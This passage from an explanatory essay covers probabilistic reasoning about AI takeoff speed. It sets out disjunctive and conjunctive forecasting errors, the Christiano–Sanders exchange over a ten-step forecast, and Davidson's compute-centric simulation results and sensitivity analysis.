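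Alternative routes always help, or at least do no harm. If the four independent steps describe one route and a second, independent route has a 15 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.24)(1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.35

The low-compute, laboratory and hardware-loop scenarios are alternative routes to a rapid takeoff, but they share some assumptions, so a second route adds less to the total probability than it would if the routes were independent. With the shared cause from the example, the first route has a 43 per cent chance, and an independent second route with a 15 per cent chance would raise the total to 51 per cent. If the second route instead has a 25 per cent chance when research is easy and 5 per cent when it is hard, it still averages 15 per cent, but the total is only 47 per cent, because the second route succeeds mostly in cases where the first would have succeeded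 anyway.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* notes that a forecaster can also overstate a probability by listing many routes to an outcome and giving each a modest chance. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. Now suppose all ten need the same breakthrough, which has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and that each route then has an independent 20 per cent chance of working. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 45 per cent.

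### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano raised most of these problems in an online discussion of the ten-step forecast, and Sanders answered him. Christiano first asked what event the 60 per cent for algorithms referred to, since later steps also cover training time and cost. Sanders said it was the chance of having, by 2043, algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. This definition clarifies the step but suggests some double counting, because algorithms that meet it would already resolve part of the difficulty counted in the next two steps.

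On learning speed, Christiano argued that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of a system in parallel. He thought 10,000 times as much parallel practice would surely cut training time at least tenfold. Even without that, a system that learned like a person but ten times as fast could gain 20 years of research experience in two years and then help automate everything else.

Sanders replied that parallel practice works well only if a computer can easily simulate the task and score the result. Self-driving cars were learning more slowly than teenagers despite huge investment, partly because their simulations were imperfect and real accidents are a harmful way to learn. He struggled to imagine how a machine would become the world's best swimming instructor by practising on children. But he was open to a higher probability, and suggested that AI might first become excellent at AI research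 and then use that skill to learn other jobs quickly.

The swimming example is a good objection to the idea that AI could automate every job, but it is a weak objection to a takeoff in the laboratory, where the relevant work is research. Research judgment is still hard to practise, however.

Christiano was most sceptical about the brain estimate, which seemed to imply that copying the human visual system would take millions of times more compute than anyone had ever used. Yet computers already matched people on many measurable vision tasks. Sanders denied that AI would have to simulate neurons precisely, and agreed that it was already far better than people at some things. He also said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate somewhat. Lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the cost step. That change alone would raise the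 final probability from 0.4 per cent to between 0.65 and 0.9 per cent.

Christiano's broadest objection was to the use of separate hurdles. If five independent quantities each follow a normal distribution, the chance that all five are above their averages is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above its average is 1 in 2, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, much better algorithms can make AI affordable even if chips improve less than expected, or the reverse.

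Sanders answered that he and his co-author had used conditional probabilities. Christiano said this did not help, and he was right about his example. The five quantities in it are independent, so conditioning changes nothing, and 1 in 32 is calculated correctly but is not the relevant probability. But his example does not describe the whole forecast. For the cost step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders weigh a range of possible software needs against expected hardware progress, as Christiano acknowledged in a correction. They treat chip production similarly.

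He had the same complaint about wars and depressions, which delay AI without making it impossible. Sanders explained that the 70 per cent for war was the chance that no war would delay the target past 2043, and that most wars would not cause such a delay. But the effect of a delay depends on how early everything else is ready. With a five-year interruption, the technology would still meet the 2043 deadline if it would otherwise arrive in 2035, but not if it would otherwise arrive in 2041.

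Someone who expects faster progress should raise several of the ten numbers together. Sanders accepted that these events would be much less likely to derail AI if it came early. Another reader noticed that the list covers only how a war could set AI back. A war over Taiwan might also lead governments to spend more on AI, and this reader estimated about a 20 per cent chance that an invasion would make the target more likely.

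Sanders eventually proposed that the biggest disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. With rapid self-improvement, algorithms, costs, robots and chips could all advance at once, and the separate estimates would look too low and too independent of one another. Self-improvement is not one of the ten steps on the list, even though it could change nearly all of them.

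### Carrying whole distributions through a model

A simulation can let good luck in one place make up for bad luck in another. Suppose AI has to become either 100 times or a million times more effective to complete some transition, which is two or six orders of magnitude. Progress runs at either 0.5 or 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. If the four combinations are equally likely, the transition takes the following time:

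| | 0.5 a year | 1.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two orders of magnitude | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| Six orders of magnitude | 12 years | 4 years |

Three of the four equally likely combinations of distance and speed finish within five years, so the chance of finishing in that time is 75 per cent. A forecaster who treats a short distance and fast progress as two necessary steps would put the chance at 25 per cent, because only one combination has both.

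In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) built a much more detailed version of this calculation for Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Takeoff usually refers to the stage after that, which Davidson guessed would take less than a year unless people chose to slow down.

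The distance in his model is the extra effective compute needed to train the more capable system. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is thin. Comparing brain sizes and IQ scores suggests about two orders of magnitude, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests about five. The distance could also be small if companies have to reorganise their work before a limited AI is useful, because AI that can take over a fifth of the work may then need to be almost as capable as AI that can take over all of it.

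The speed comes from three quantities that multiply:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson estimated that human investment alone would grow effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude would take eight years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks gave 12 years. When he let AI help with software research, chip research and the rest of the economy, the time fell to five years.

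AI's help grows as it takes over more tasks. If AI automates half of them, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output even if AI only matches the people it replaces. If AI labour on the automated half were unlimited, output would rise at most eightfold, under Davidson's assumption about how much the unautomated tasks limit output. At 75 per cent automation, the two gains are fourfold and at most 64-fold, so much of the acceleration comes as automation nears completion.

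Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations, each with a random value for every parameter between a cautious and an aggressive estimate. He let some parameters move together because, for example, when spending on software research grows quickly, spending on chip research usually does too. He also redrew combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy, because in 2023 it could not. Redrawing made large gaps less common and lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

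The table shows how many years it takes to go from 20 to 100 per cent automation. The right-hand column comes from a second set of simulations, in which training fully capable AI takes about 100,000 times less compute.

| Share of simulations at or below this time | Median training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Median training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
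| 50% | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

Both requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. Davidson concluded that even if progress is continuous, a takeoff has about a 15 per cent chance of lasting less than a year and about a 60 per cent chance of lasting less than five years. He added roughly 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff of less than a year, mostly to account for a possible sudden jump in capabilities.

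To see which inputs mattered, he moved each from its cautious to its aggressive value and held the others fixed. These had the largest effects on takeoff speed, in descending order:

1. The compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task.
2. The gap between that system and one that can do a fifth of the tasks.
3. How much faster research goes when the research effort doubles.
4. The returns to software research.
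5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How strongly the tasks AI can't do hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking can replace a larger training run.

The training requirement comes first for two reasons. It limits the gap between a partly capable and a fully capable system, which can't be larger than the gap between today's models and the fully capable one. Also, if the requirement is low, companies are still using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so they can cross much of the gap just by moving more chips into one training run.

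Some of the inputs are now out of date. Davidson assumed that software quality doubled every two and a half years, but most recent estimates have algorithmic efficiency at least tripling every year. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, four orders of magnitude take four years even without further acceleration. The correction may be smaller than this suggests, because if past software progress was faster than Davidson thought, each observed improvement in capability also took more effective compute, and the remaining gap could be wider.

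The simulation also assumes that researchers will improve and scale up current methods, so it leaves out the low-compute scenarios. It omits training data and most delays in putting AI to use, though Davidson extended his estimates by about 30 per cent to allow for such delays. He said his probabilities were still changing a great deal. He also thought he had probably made some parameters too strongly correlated, which would exaggerate the chances of very short and very long takeoffs. Running the simulation ten thousand times reduces random error but doesn't correct errors in the inputs.

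### Three meanings of "weakest link"

People who argue about the weakest assumption behind a takeoff scenario may mean the least probable one, the one with the poorest evidence, or the one that most affects the result. These can be three different assumptions.

Suppose an outcome requires A, B and either C or a substitute for C. A has a 40 per cent chance, a figure well supported by data. B has a 60 per cent chance, give or take 20 points. C might be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent likely, but its substitute works 90 per cent of the time. If C has a 50 per cent chance, C or its substitute succeeds 95 per cent of the time, so the outcome has a probability of 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.95, or about 23 per cent.

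| Assumption | Best guess | Plausible range | Probability of the outcome across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 38–42% | 22–24% |
| B | 60% | 40–80% | 15–30% |
| C | 50% | 10–90% | 22–24% |

Assumption A is the least probable and C has the poorest evidence, but B has the most influence on the combined probability. Someone arguing that the outcome is unlikely would point to A, but funding for a single study should go to B, because even perfect knowledge of C would change the combined probability by only about one percentage point.

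In the ten-step forecast, the three meanings more or less coincide in the cost step. It has the lowest probability, rests on an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 either way, and has the most room to raise the combined probability. Raising this step to 100 per cent would multiply the combined probability by more than six, while certainty that no depression will interfere would increase it by only a twentieth.

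Most inputs in Davidson's framework can't be ranked as more or less probable, because they are quantities. The training requirement, for example, could be larger or smaller, so it has no single probability of being true. An input's influence also depends on whether the question is how fast takeoff happens or when full automation arrives. With the training requirement fixed, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because weaker systems start helping with research earlier.

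Changing one input at a time can also hide how inputs interact. If a shortage of compute for experiments limits research to twice its present pace, even very high returns to research will not produce a tenfold acceleration. Without that limit, whether a takeoff happens at all may depend on the returns.
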